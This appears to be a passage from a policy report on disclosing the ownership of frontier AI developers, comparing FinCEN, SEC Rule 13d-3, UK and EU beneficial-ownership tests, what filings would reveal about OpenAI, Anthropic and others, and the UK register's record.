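The changes to the bank rule that FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026 would not affect who counts as an owner. The proposal would keep both the 25 percent test and the requirement to identify one person in control, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026).

The proposal mainly changes when banks must identify a customer's owners. The 2016 rule required them to do so every time the customer opened an account. Under the proposal, a bank would do so when the customer opened its first account, when the bank learned something that cast doubt on the earlier information, and whenever its own risk procedures called for it. FinCEN has allowed this by a temporary order since February. In *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale welcomes the change because it sees little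 value in asking a customer the same questions again.

The proposal would also write into the regulation itself the details that a bank must collect about each owner: name, date of birth, address and identifying number. For a non-US person, the number could be a passport number, along with the issuing country. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number. They could ask about an owner's immigration status if there were signs of risk, although Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) warns that doing so could expose them to discrimination claims. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and a final rule would take effect 90 days after publication.

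An AI registry that adopted the bank definition would therefore cover the same owners whether or not FinCEN finalises the proposal. But the CTA also requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule, and WilmerHale notes that FinCEN has left that to a separate rulemaking. Copying the definition into the Under Secretary's regulation, rather than referring to the bank rule, would prevent a change that FinCEN made for banks from altering which owners AI developers had to name.

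The passport requirement might be more useful to borrow than the definition, because the FRONTIER Act's statement does not include an owner's country of origin.

### One chain of ownership under each test

Suppose a fund holds 12 percent of a private developer. A foreign state's investment company supplied 45 percent of the fund's money, a pension scheme supplied 40 percent, and smaller investors supplied the rest. The fund's manager alone decides how to vote the developer's shares and when to sell them.

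The simplest way to look through the fund is to multiply the stakes along the chain:

- State investor: 12 percent × 45 percent = 5.4 percent of the developer.
- Pension scheme: 12 percent × 40 percent = 4.8 percent.

At a 5 percent threshold, the developer must name the state investor but not the pension scheme. An investor needs 41.7 percent of the fund to reach the threshold, because 41.7 percent of the fund's 12 percent stake is 5 percent of the developer. The developer would also have to name the fund itself, which holds its 12 percent directly.

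Rule 13d-3 gives nearly the opposite answer. The manager beneficially owns all 12 percent, even if none of the money is its own, and the two investors beneficially own nothing. Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act* describes this as normal for listed companies, where an investment manager with more than 5 percent of a class must file a report. The state investor would become a beneficial owner only if it had some power over the shares, such as a right to be consulted on votes that amounted to sharing the decision, or if it could dismiss the manager and take back the shares within 60 days.

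This stake falls below every 25 percent threshold, because even an investor who had supplied all of the fund's money would hold only 12 percent of the developer. A bank would still record one of the developer's senior managers, and the CTA would still cover its senior officers, but both would do so whether or not the fund had invested. The fund's manager could be covered by the CTA or the UK test if it had real influence over the developer's decisions, but 12 percent of the votes does not usually give that much influence by itself.

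The American anti-crime tests also work poorly for a state investor, because they cover only individuals and nobody owns a government. If the foreign state held 60 percent of the developer, a bank would have no individual to name as the owner of that stake. UK law deals with this problem by treating governments as individuals. The FRONTIER Act's reference to "persons or entities" would also solve it for current owners, unless the regulator adopted an individuals-only definition.

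Multiplication can also miss people who control a developer, because it measures their financial share rather than their power. Suppose a businessman owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 12 percent of the developer. Multiplying gives him 3.1 percent, well under the threshold. Yet he controls B through A, so he decides how B votes all of its shares. Each additional majority-owned layer would reduce his calculated stake without reducing his control over those votes.

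The UK rule follows control instead. Someone with a majority stake in a company counts as holding everything the company holds, so the businessman would have the full 12 percent. Someone with 45 percent and no other form of control counts as holding none of it, so the state investor in the first example would have none of the fund's shares. The EU regulation uses multiplication for ownership and traces control separately, which identifies more people but takes more work.

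The best test depends on its purpose. An official who wants to know who could swing a shareholder vote needs the name of the fund's manager, not the state investor. But if the official is worried that a foreign government could threaten to withhold money from the manager's next fund, they need the investor's name, which a test based on Rule 13d-3 would not reveal.

### Stakes that a percentage test can miss

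A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or fund that holds a single investment, often for many investors. If one manager sets up five SPVs and each buys 4.9 percent of a developer, none reaches 5 percent. Together they hold 24.5 percent, which could easily be the largest block of votes.

Rule 13d-3 handles this case well because it adds together all shares of the same class that a person beneficially owns, whatever form the ownership takes. A manager who votes the shares of all five SPVs therefore has 24.5 percent. The rule also covers anyone who uses a trust, proxy or other device as part of a scheme to avoid reporting. Under the 25 percent tests, the manager would fall half a percentage point short and would not count as a beneficial owner unless its influence over the developer met a control test.

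Adding up stakes matters for the investors as well. An investor who supplied 30 percent of the money in each SPV holds about 1.5 percent of the developer through each one and 7.35 percent in total. The EU regulation requires adding these stakes together, and so does any sensible version of a 5 percent multiplication test, since otherwise an investor could stay off the list by splitting its money among several SPVs.

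The five SPVs might instead have five managers who have agreed to vote together. Section 13(d) treats people who act together to acquire, hold or sell shares as a group and combines their stakes, and the UK treats joint voting arrangements similarly. Such an agreement is hard to prove because investors talk to each other all the time. The SEC (2023) issued guidance on how the group test applies to common kinds of contact between shareholders.

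Rule 13d-3 counts shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days, including through an option. For example, if a developer has 100 million shares, an investor might hold 3 million of them and an option to buy 3 million new ones next month. The option shares are added to both the investor's holding and the total, giving the investor 6 million out of 103 million shares, or 5.8 percent. If the investor couldn't use the option for another year, its stake would be 3 percent. The 60-day limit doesn't apply if the investor acquired the option in order to influence control of the company.

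Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, are harder to classify. Young companies often issue notes that convert only when the company next raises money. An investor might lend $2 billion to a developer on terms that value the existing shares at $20 billion. On conversion, the investor would own 2/22 of the company, or about 9 percent. Until then, it probably wouldn't count as a beneficial owner of those shares under Rule 13d-3, because it can't make the next funding round happen within 60 days. The CTA regulations treat options and similar rights as if the holder had already exercised them, with no time limit. That approach suits private developers better, although somebody still has to estimate the conversion price.

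Cash-settled derivatives can give an investor the gain or loss on shares without delivering the shares. In 2022, the SEC proposed treating holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners. In 2023, it instead issued guidance on how the existing rule could already cover them, for example where the contract gave the holder some influence over how the shares were voted.

A test based on equity alone can also miss a powerful owner whose shares carry extra votes. Suppose a founder holds 4 of a developer's 100 shares, and each of the 4 carries ten votes and the rest carry one. The founder has only 4 percent of the equity but 40 of the 136 votes, or 29 percent. The UK and EU tests cover votes as well as shares. The CTA regulations calculate a stake in a corporation both by votes and by value and use the higher figure. The bank rule mentions only "equity interests", and the law firm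 Thompson Coburn (2018) noted that FinCEN's answers to banks' questions had not dealt with companies whose classes of shares carry different voting rights.

Rule 13d-3 measures ownership as a percentage of each class of shares. Private companies tend to issue a new class in each funding round, so an investor with 1 percent of the developer might hold half of one class. A 5 percent test applied to each class could therefore produce dozens of unneeded names. The FRONTIER Act refers to an interest "in such developer", which suggests a percentage of the whole company, and a regulation should make that explicit.

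Finally, a person can control a company without any economic stake. A trust or non-profit might own no ordinary shares but have a contractual right to appoint five of a developer's nine directors. The CTA, UK and EU tests all cover a right to appoint a majority of the board. Rule 13d-3 would cover it only if it came with voting shares. The bank rule requires the bank to identify one individual who runs the company, so the bank would probably record the chief executive and not the trust or non-profit.

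A right to appoint one director out of nine is more of a judgement call. It doesn't meet the majority tests, but an investor with one seat and a veto over the annual budget may have more influence than a passive shareholder with 10 percent. The broad "significant influence" and "substantial control" tests are meant for such cases, but they are the hardest to apply, and a company's lawyers can usually find an argument for not naming someone.

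### What definition a regulator could adopt

The Under Secretary may lack the power to adopt any definition, because deciding who is an owner arguably goes beyond setting the form of the statement and the procedure for filing it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable. The safest definition would stay close to what "beneficially own" already means.

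This favours Rule 13d-3 as a starting point. It is used with a 5 percent threshold, it applies to entities as well as individuals, and securities lawyers have worked with it for decades. Item 403 of the SEC's Regulation S-K is also a close precedent for using the rule in a form that the company files. It requires listed companies to disclose their large shareholders, and its text, as FindLaw reproduces it, adopts Rule 13d-3 to determine who they are.

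Rule 13d-3 alone would leave out the passive state investor, though, and foreign money is one of the better reasons to have an ownership filing at all. A fuller definition would treat a person or entity as a 5 percent owner if it had at least 5 percent of the developer's votes or value, counting each share once, from any of the following:

- shares that it can vote or sell, alone or with others;
- its proportion of shares held by funds and companies in which it invests, added up across all of them;
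- all shares held by a company or fund that it controls;
- shares that it could obtain through options or convertible notes, whenever they fall due.

This would put both the fund's manager and the state investor on the list for the same 12 percent. The form should therefore ask for the size and type of each stake, or a reader could count the same shares twice. According to Hodgson Russ, the SEC's forms for large shareholders already ask for the percentage held, whether the filer has sole or shared power over the shares, and the filer's citizenship or place of organisation.

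The burden on developers should be modest. A private company knows its direct shareholders. It would need to ask each one with 5 percent or more who votes the shares and whether any investor behind them has a large enough stake to count as a beneficial owner. Often no investor does. For example, if a fund holds 6 percent of the developer, an investor would need more than 83 percent of the fund to reach 5 percent through that fund alone.

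Finding people who have spread their money across several small holders costs more. If the developer had to question every holder of at least 1 percent, it would send up to a hundred letters. At three hours of legal work per letter and an assumed $1,000 an hour, that would cost up to $300,000, or 0.03 percent of the federal bill's $1 billion spending threshold. Later years should cost less. FinCEN's proposal would let a bank rely on information a customer had previously certified if the customer confirmed it was still accurate, and an AI registry could treat annual renewals the same way.

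Funds may object more than developers. Many promise their investors confidentiality, and state investors often especially want it. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no power to make a fund identify its investors, whereas a UK company can send a formal notice and eventually freeze the shares of an owner who ignores it. Two unrelated funds also have no way of knowing that they share an investor. Section 13(d) avoids much of this problem by making investors report their own stakes, but the bill places the whole duty on the developer. A fair rule would let the developer certify its indirect owners to the best of its knowledge after reasonable inquiries, and require it to name any shareholders that refused to reply.

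A broad definition would be least reasonable for the five-year look-back. Finding out who had invested in a fund four years ago, or who then held an option that has since expired, could take longer than completing the rest of the form. The Under Secretary could limit the look-back to direct shareholders and the managers who voted their shares, at least for the first filing.

A federal regulation could not easily cover the trust that appoints five directors and owns nothing, because the bill covers people with "a 5 percent or greater interest" and a right to appoint directors is hard to express as a percentage. New York's office could ask about such a right under its wider power over the statement's contents. For the federal registry, Congress would have to add a clause covering anyone with the right to appoint or remove a majority of the directors. Developers would not need to investigate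 to comply, since the right will be in their own charter or in a contract they have signed.

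## What would the filings show about today's developers?

Among the developers that exist in December 2026, only OpenAI would file anything informative under the ownership clause. Most of its large rivals are listed companies or belong to one, so they would only have to name owners of 50 percent or more, and they generally have none. Safe Superintelligence, a private laboratory whose owners are much less well known, probably wouldn't have to file.

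Two large developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic began trading on November 19, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private. It confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in the autumn that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

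The table measures each stake as a share of the company's equity. Counting votes as well would probably add three owners: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk at SpaceX, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders.

| Developer | Status, December 2026 | Owners it would name | Already public | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, perhaps Amazon | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27% (October 2025); SoftBank about 11% (December 2025) | Any unreported owner above 5%; former owners |
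| Anthropic | Listed | None | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7% (November 2026) | Nothing |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which is listed | SpaceX | SpaceX's purchase of xAI (February 2026) | Nothing |
| Alphabet | Listed | None | Its two founders have just over half the votes (2025) | Nothing |
| Meta | Listed | None | Zuckerberg has about 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes (2025) | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Listed | None | Vanguard and BlackRock, 7–10% each (2025) | Nothing |
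| Safe Superintelligence | Private | Probably no filing | Some investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia (April 2025) | Nothing, unless the law covered smaller developers |
| DeepSeek | Private, Chinese | Its founder, if it had to file | Founder about 84% (early 2025) | Perhaps a minority owner |

Microsoft would have to file only if it had trained its own frontier model, since hosting OpenAI's models does not count. A listed group could also file through the subsidiary that trains its models, and the subsidiary would name its parent, as xAI would.

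### OpenAI

OpenAI became a more conventional company, with ordinary shares, in October 2025. Immediately afterwards, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The Foundation held 26 percent. That December, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, put its stake at about 11 percent.

These figures are out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, so the new shares made up about 14 percent of the company. Existing shareholders who bought none of them had their stakes reduced by about a seventh. That would have left Microsoft with about 23 percent and the Foundation with about 22 percent. SoftBank invested another $30 billion, which would leave it with about 13 percent.

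Amazon is the borderline case. OpenAI announced in February that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion paid immediately and the rest subject to conditions. At the March valuation, the full investment would buy about 5.9 percent of OpenAI, but the first payment only 1.8 percent. OpenAI might have to name Amazon, but only if the rest of the money had arrived or the regulator counted shares that Amazon could receive later.

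OpenAI's filing would most likely list three or four names that anyone who follows the company already knows. It wouldn't give percentages, so the Foundation, which appoints the board, would look the same as an investor with 6 percent. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the 2025 reorganisation and would not appear unless that has changed.

The list would still have some value, because OpenAI would be telling the state, with a penalty for lying, that nobody else owned 5 percent. Newspaper reports can't establish that, because they only cover investments that somebody announced or leaked. The SEC should already have a similar list in the draft prospectus, but the public can't read it.

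The look-back is the part most likely to reveal something new, and the hardest to complete. It covers a developer's predecessors, and before October 2025 OpenAI's investors held capped claims on its profits. These claims didn't correspond to any obvious percentage of the company, because an investor's share of the profits would have fallen as profits grew. OpenAI's lawyers would have to choose a method for calculating the percentages, and their choice could change which former investors counted as owners.

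### What a listing did to Anthropic's filing

If New York's duty had applied on November 18, 2026, Anthropic would have had to name Amazon and Google. They were its only disclosed large shareholders, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, which put Google's stake before the offering at about 12.6 percent. A day later, the 50 percent rule applied, so Anthropic would not have had to name either company.

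Neither Amazon nor Google is close to owning 50 percent of Anthropic. An amended prospectus of November 17, cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, gave Amazon 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent after the offering. Anthropic then enlarged the offering, which would have trimmed both stakes slightly. Amazon also holds convertible notes. Full conversion would give it 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8 percent, still less than half of what the rule requires.

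The two companies' contracts with Anthropic also cap their stakes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the caps as 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google. Amazon's cap must be based on a larger share count than the 14.7 percent figure, presumably one that includes shares not yet issued. Either company would need to completely renegotiate its contract and spend a great deal of money to reach New York's threshold.

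The SEC's large-shareholder reports may not fill this gap, because they cover only voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N stock, which has no votes. Class N shares generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so neither company can simply convert its shares and vote them. Both could therefore have a good argument that they need not file these reports on Anthropic.

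Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are already largely public, since Anthropic disclosed both in its prospectus and the two investors discuss them in their own accounts. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* notes that legal filings had already revealed a 14 percent Google stake in 2025. But if Amazon sold half of its shares privately in 2028, it isn't clear that any SEC or New York ownership rule would require a prompt report.

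By contrast, the listing makes smaller investors more visible. Investment managers with at least $100 million of listed American shares must report their holdings, even small ones, to the SEC every quarter. The first reports to include Anthropic will cover holdings on December 31, 2026 and are due in mid-February 2027. They should reveal many owners of 1 or 2 percent, whom a registry with a 5 percent threshold would not have named even while Anthropic was private.

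The same thing would happen to OpenAI if it went public in 2027. It would report its 5 percent owners to New York in January, but its next statement would probably name none. An official who wanted a continuous record would have to move from one agency's files to another's.

### Control without an equity stake

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, an arrangement that *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares to those of other technology founders. Two of the classes each consist of a single share with no economic value, and together those two shares carry most of the power to decide who runs the company.

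The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's one Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts that majority at four of the seven directors. The Trust does not vote on other shareholder matters.

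Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the one Class F share. That share always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Any four founders can decide how to cast those votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7 percent of Anthropic, which implies about 13.1 billion shares in total and roughly 1.8 percent for each founder. So four people who together own about 7 percent of the company can direct a majority of the votes. None of them would have appeared as a current owner under the 5 percent rule, even before the listing.

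An equity test would miss both the Trust and Founder LLC, so a registry would need two other tests to describe who controls Anthropic. A test based on votes would identify Founder LLC but not the Trust. The Trust would be identified by a test based on the right to appoint most of the board, which Founder LLC would not meet because it can elect only three directors.

A filing's description of who controls Anthropic might not stay accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Control could therefore pass from the founders to the Trust without anyone selling a share, and a list of equity owners would not show the change.

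Founder LLC could bring Amazon and Google back into the filing. The New York State Senate's text of section 1428 applies the 5 percent rule if either the developer or its "ultimate parent" is privately held. Founder LLC is private, so if its 50.1 percent of the votes makes it Anthropic's parent, Anthropic must name everyone with 5 percent, even though Anthropic itself is listed. Anthropic could reply that a parent normally controls the board, and Founder LLC doesn't. That seems the better argument, but Anthropic weakens it by telling investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

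Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document that listed companies send to shareholders before their annual meeting, reported that Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each, but owned only about 13 percent of the company. Meta's filing would name no one if an "interest" means equity, and only Zuckerberg if votes count, but his voting control is already public.

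Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Alphabet's founders, together held just over half of its votes in 2025, about a quarter each. Even under a test that counted votes, Alphabet would name neither of them unless a regulator treated them as a group. Musk held roughly 40 percent of SpaceX's equity and nearly 80 percent of its votes before the 2026 merger and share sale, which changed both figures. SpaceX would name him under a test based on votes, but probably not under one based on equity.

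Financial Express also reports two details that show how unclear the word "owner" can be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts in his holdings 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised charitable funds, because he has the right to vote them. Yasmin Razavi, a director and a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, disclaims beneficial ownership of Spark's shares, although she helps manage the entities that run several of its funds. Neither stake is large enough to matter to a registry. But if the manager of a fund with 6 percent of a private developer made the same disclaimer, the developer might not list that manager as an owner.

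### FTX and the look-back

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, is the obvious test of the look-back. It had roughly 8 percent of Anthropic from a 2021 investment, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold about two-thirds of the shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, and sold the rest later that year for about $450 million. *Anthropic's S-1* gives the $884 million as the price of the whole stake.

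If Anthropic were still private, its filing on January 1, 2027 would have had to look back to January 1, 2022. FTX's stake fell below 5 percent in the spring of 2024, so FTX would have been listed until the spring of 2029. The seven founders might have been listed too. A holding of 240 million shares would have been at least 5 percent of the company if Anthropic had no more than 4.8 billion shares, adjusted for later splits. That is quite plausible for early 2022, before it had raised most of its money.

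Because Anthropic listed six weeks before New York's duty begins, the look-back does not apply and FTX won't appear in its filing. Without the listing, Anthropic could still have argued that the statute, read literally, does not cover FTX. The statute requires disclosure of former owners of "such owner or its predecessors", and FTX owned part of Anthropic, not part of one of its owners. A court would probably reject this argument because the statute's next sentence uses "such owner" to mean the developer, but the legislature should correct the wording.

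It isn't clear how an official would use FTX's name in 2027. The investment was widely reported, FTX no longer exists as a business, and its estate has no remaining stake. The information would have been much more useful in early 2022, when the exchange owned a large part of an AI laboratory and nobody outside knew the exchange was failing. A list of current owners would have shown the stake then, without a look-back.

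The look-back would have disclosed FTX, the bankrupt seller, but not the largest buyer of its Anthropic stake in 2024, a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government fund. That company paid about $500 million of the little over $1.3 billion that FTX's whole stake brought in, so it bought about 37 percent of the stake, or some 3 percent of Anthropic.

A look-back is more useful for a company that has rearranged its ownership shortly before filing. If an investor cut its stake from 12 percent to 4.9 percent in December to avoid appearing on the January form, the developer would still have to name that investor. No large developer is known to have done this, though the rule may help deter it.

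### Stakes in rival developers

Several of the largest investors in frontier developers build competing models or own stakes in more than one developer, but very little of this would appear in the filings.

| Investor | Stakes in developers | Would a filing show them? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Anthropic, 13.7% (November 2026); SpaceX, part of just under 10% bought with Fidelity (January 2015); Safe Superintelligence, size unknown (April 2025) | None of them |
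| Amazon | Anthropic, 14.7% (November 2026); OpenAI, up to about 5.9% (agreed February 2026) | OpenAI, if the whole investment counts |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, about 27% (October 2025); Anthropic, part of a $26 billion private placement (November 2026) | OpenAI only |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, about 3.5% (agreed February 2026); Anthropic, part of the same placement (November 2026); Safe Superintelligence, size unknown (April 2025) | None of them |

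Alphabet is the clearest example of what the filings would miss. It builds the Gemini models and has invested in three competitors, but two of those competitors belong to listed companies and the third is probably too small to have to file.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the two cloud companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at the offering price. Such stakes could weaken competition, but Google would still have plenty of reason to compete with Anthropic. Suppose Google won a contract from Anthropic that was worth $100 million in profit to whichever company held it. Google would gain $100 million directly and lose $13.7 million through its share of Anthropic, leaving it $86.3 million better off. The effect would be stronger for an investor with a 40 percent stake, though anyone worried about a race between laboratories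 might welcome weaker competition.

A more serious worry is that an investor could learn a competitor's plans. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also provide its computers and sell its models, and they could learn a lot from doing so. A registry that listed them only as shareholders would not show whether they had access to confidential information.

The filings could still help if officials compared them. If an investor appeared in two developers' filings, competition authorities would have reason to ask what rights it had. But with a 5 percent threshold and an exemption for listed companies, officials would have nothing to match. A simple remedy would be to ask each developer to list the other frontier developers that it, or any shareholder with a seat on its board, had invested in.

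### Sovereign funds

A 5 percent stake in one of the largest developers costs tens of billions of dollars, more than most sovereign funds would put into a single company. At the offering price, Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 5 percent cost about $55 billion. At the March valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI cost about $43 billion.

Two sovereign investors in frontier AI developers, GIC and MGX, would not appear in a registry. GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, is among the largest known sovereign investors in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable puts GIC's total investment at more than $4.5 billion since 2025. Even if GIC had spent all of that in September 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, it would have bought only about 2.5 percent of the company. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic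 and xAI, and its stakes also appear to be well below 5 percent.

Tracing the money behind other investors would not add much. SoftBank, for example, invested in OpenAI through its second Vision Fund, which has relied on SoftBank's own money. A careful filing would rule out the concern that a foreign state stands behind the stake, which might arise because SoftBank's first Vision Fund took tens of billions of dollars from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi.

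At most, the filings would probably rule out government stakes of 5 percent or more. If the regulator counted indirect stakes, a private developer would have to check whether any government had reached that threshold, and would face a penalty for a false answer. This would be somewhat useful to national security officials, although they would presumably prefer to know about a 2.5 percent holder with a right to inspect the company's plans.

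A percentage threshold works better for smaller companies. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, so a 5 percent stake cost $1.6 billion, which a sovereign fund or a single rich individual could easily afford. A 5 percent rule would therefore most easily identify the owners of companies that don't have to file.

### Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese developers

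Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in 2024. The company has no product and no known revenue, so it would not meet the federal or New York revenue test. It also has not announced a frontier model.

The company raised $1 billion in September 2024, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and named five investors. Together they would have received 20 percent, so an equal split would have given each 4 percent, and any investor that took more than a quarter of the round would have crossed the 5 percent line. Daniel Gross, one of the founders, left for Meta in 2025. If he kept a founder's stake, someone working for a rival owned a large part of the company. Ownership filings are good at uncovering facts like this, but neither law would require one.

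DeepSeek's filing would be unlikely to surprise anyone. Reports from early 2025, based on Chinese company records, said its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84 percent of the company through a chain of other entities, and associates from his hedge fund held most of the rest. The filing would name Liang and perhaps one or two of those associates. DeepSeek may not have to file, though. Its V3 model, from December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion weights for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the frontier threshold. Its later models are bigger, but a developer this efficient can stay below the threshold for longer than its American competitors.

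Alibaba, a listed company that develops the Qwen models, reported that as of March 2024 it owned about 36 percent of Moonshot AI, which makes the competing Kimi models. If Moonshot met the size thresholds, its filing would name Alibaba unless later investors had diluted the stake to almost nothing.

Equity is a particularly poor guide to state influence in China. In 2021 a government-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, a major AI developer, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A 5 percent disclosure threshold would leave that investor out. The Chinese government also has many ways to influence a company in which it owns nothing.

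### Lenders, suppliers and everything else on the form

A list of shareholders can miss the influence that suppliers have over a developer. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total roughly $895.4 billion. Almost all of that is for computing, and $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A supplier that delivered late or demanded new terms could change Anthropic's plans more than a shareholder with a 6 percent stake and no board seat could.

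Many of those suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* lists computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI. It puts computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia at up to $120.5 billion. The SpaceXAI contract therefore gives Musk some commercial influence over a direct rival, but neither registry covers contracts.

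The filings would also omit lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes from the chip company Broadcom pay Anthropic's chip rent. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $54 billion after three years. Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. An investor with that power might well influence how quickly Anthropic releases products, regardless of how many votes it holds.

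Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google for distribution. It made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which estimates that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

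A short ownership form can't reasonably be expected to describe all of this, but a regulator could ask developers to name any lender or supplier that provides more than, say, a fifth of their funding or computing power. Anthropic has already disclosed much of that to investors, and OpenAI will have to when it publishes its own prospectus. The question would mostly matter for private developers with no plans to go public.

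A developer could also train a model ten times larger than its last one, or discover that someone had stolen its weights, and its ownership statement would still be accurate. Even Anthropic's prospectus contains more information about safety than the registry form would, since it warns investors about AI's "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu.

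## What have ownership registers achieved, and where have they failed?

Nobody can yet judge an ownership register for AI developers, because New York's filing requirement has not begun. But several governments have for years run ownership registers covering companies in general. These have helped investigators who already had a reason to look at a company. They have been much worse at catching owners who lie, mainly because hardly anyone checked the filings.

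| Register | Who files | Who can see it | Checks on a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, people with significant control (2016) | Most UK companies | Anyone, free | Almost none until 2024; identity checks since November 2025 |
| Slovakia, public-sector partners (2017) | Firms that take large sums of public money | Anyone, free | A lawyer, bank or similar professional verifies the owners |
| UK, overseas entities (2022) | Foreign entities that own UK land | Anyone, apart from most details of trusts | A regulated professional verifies the owners |
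| US, Corporate Transparency Act (2024) | Most small companies; since March 2025, only those formed abroad | Approved agencies | The company sends an image of an identity document |

### The UK's public register

Since June 2016, most British companies have had to report their people with significant control to Companies House, the government's company registrar. Companies House publishes the names online and lets anyone download the whole register. The cost to companies has been small, with an average of £287 and a median of £125 among those surveyed for a 2019 government review.

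Because the register was free to download, outsiders could test all of it. For *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the anti-corruption group Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK went through the records of more than four million companies. About 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old, and one had not been born yet. In 328 cases a company appeared to own itself through a loop, such as company A naming company B as its owner and B naming A. More than 335,000 companies reported having no beneficial owner.

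Some of this was innocent. Many of the owners listed as infants were probably adults whose accountant had entered the filing date as the date of birth. A company with five equal shareholders has nobody above the 25 percent threshold and is right to report no owner. The British subsidiary of a foreign AI laboratory could properly do the same if nobody controlled its parent. But a criminal who had split his company among five nominees could file the same statement, and a reader could not tell the two apart. A company could also state that it was still looking for its owners and report nothing further.

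Until 2024, Companies House generally had to accept any form that was completely filled in, however implausible the answers. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, demonstrated this by registering a company with the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, and then told the government what he had done. The government prosecuted Brewer, and in 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs. Officials announced this as the first conviction of its kind.

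The best early sign that disclosure had changed behaviour came from Scottish limited partnerships, which had become popular with money launderers from the former Soviet Union. The partnerships had to start naming their owners in June 2017, and Global Witness found that new registrations were then about 80 percent below their late-2015 peak. Newspaper exposés probably contributed to the drop, and launderers could easily switch to another kind of partnership, so the amount of money laundered may have fallen by much less.

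The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers it had lacked. Since March 2024, the registrar has been able to question a filing, demand evidence for it, reject it or remove it from the register. Companies House has used these powers to remove tens of thousands of false addresses.

Identity checks became compulsory on November 18, 2025. Directors and registered owners must prove who they are through a government website or an approved agent, such as an accountant. People already on the register got a transition year, with deadlines that depended on the company's annual filing date or, for owners who were not directors, their month of birth. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need verification, but only about one million had done it voluntarily by the time the duty began.

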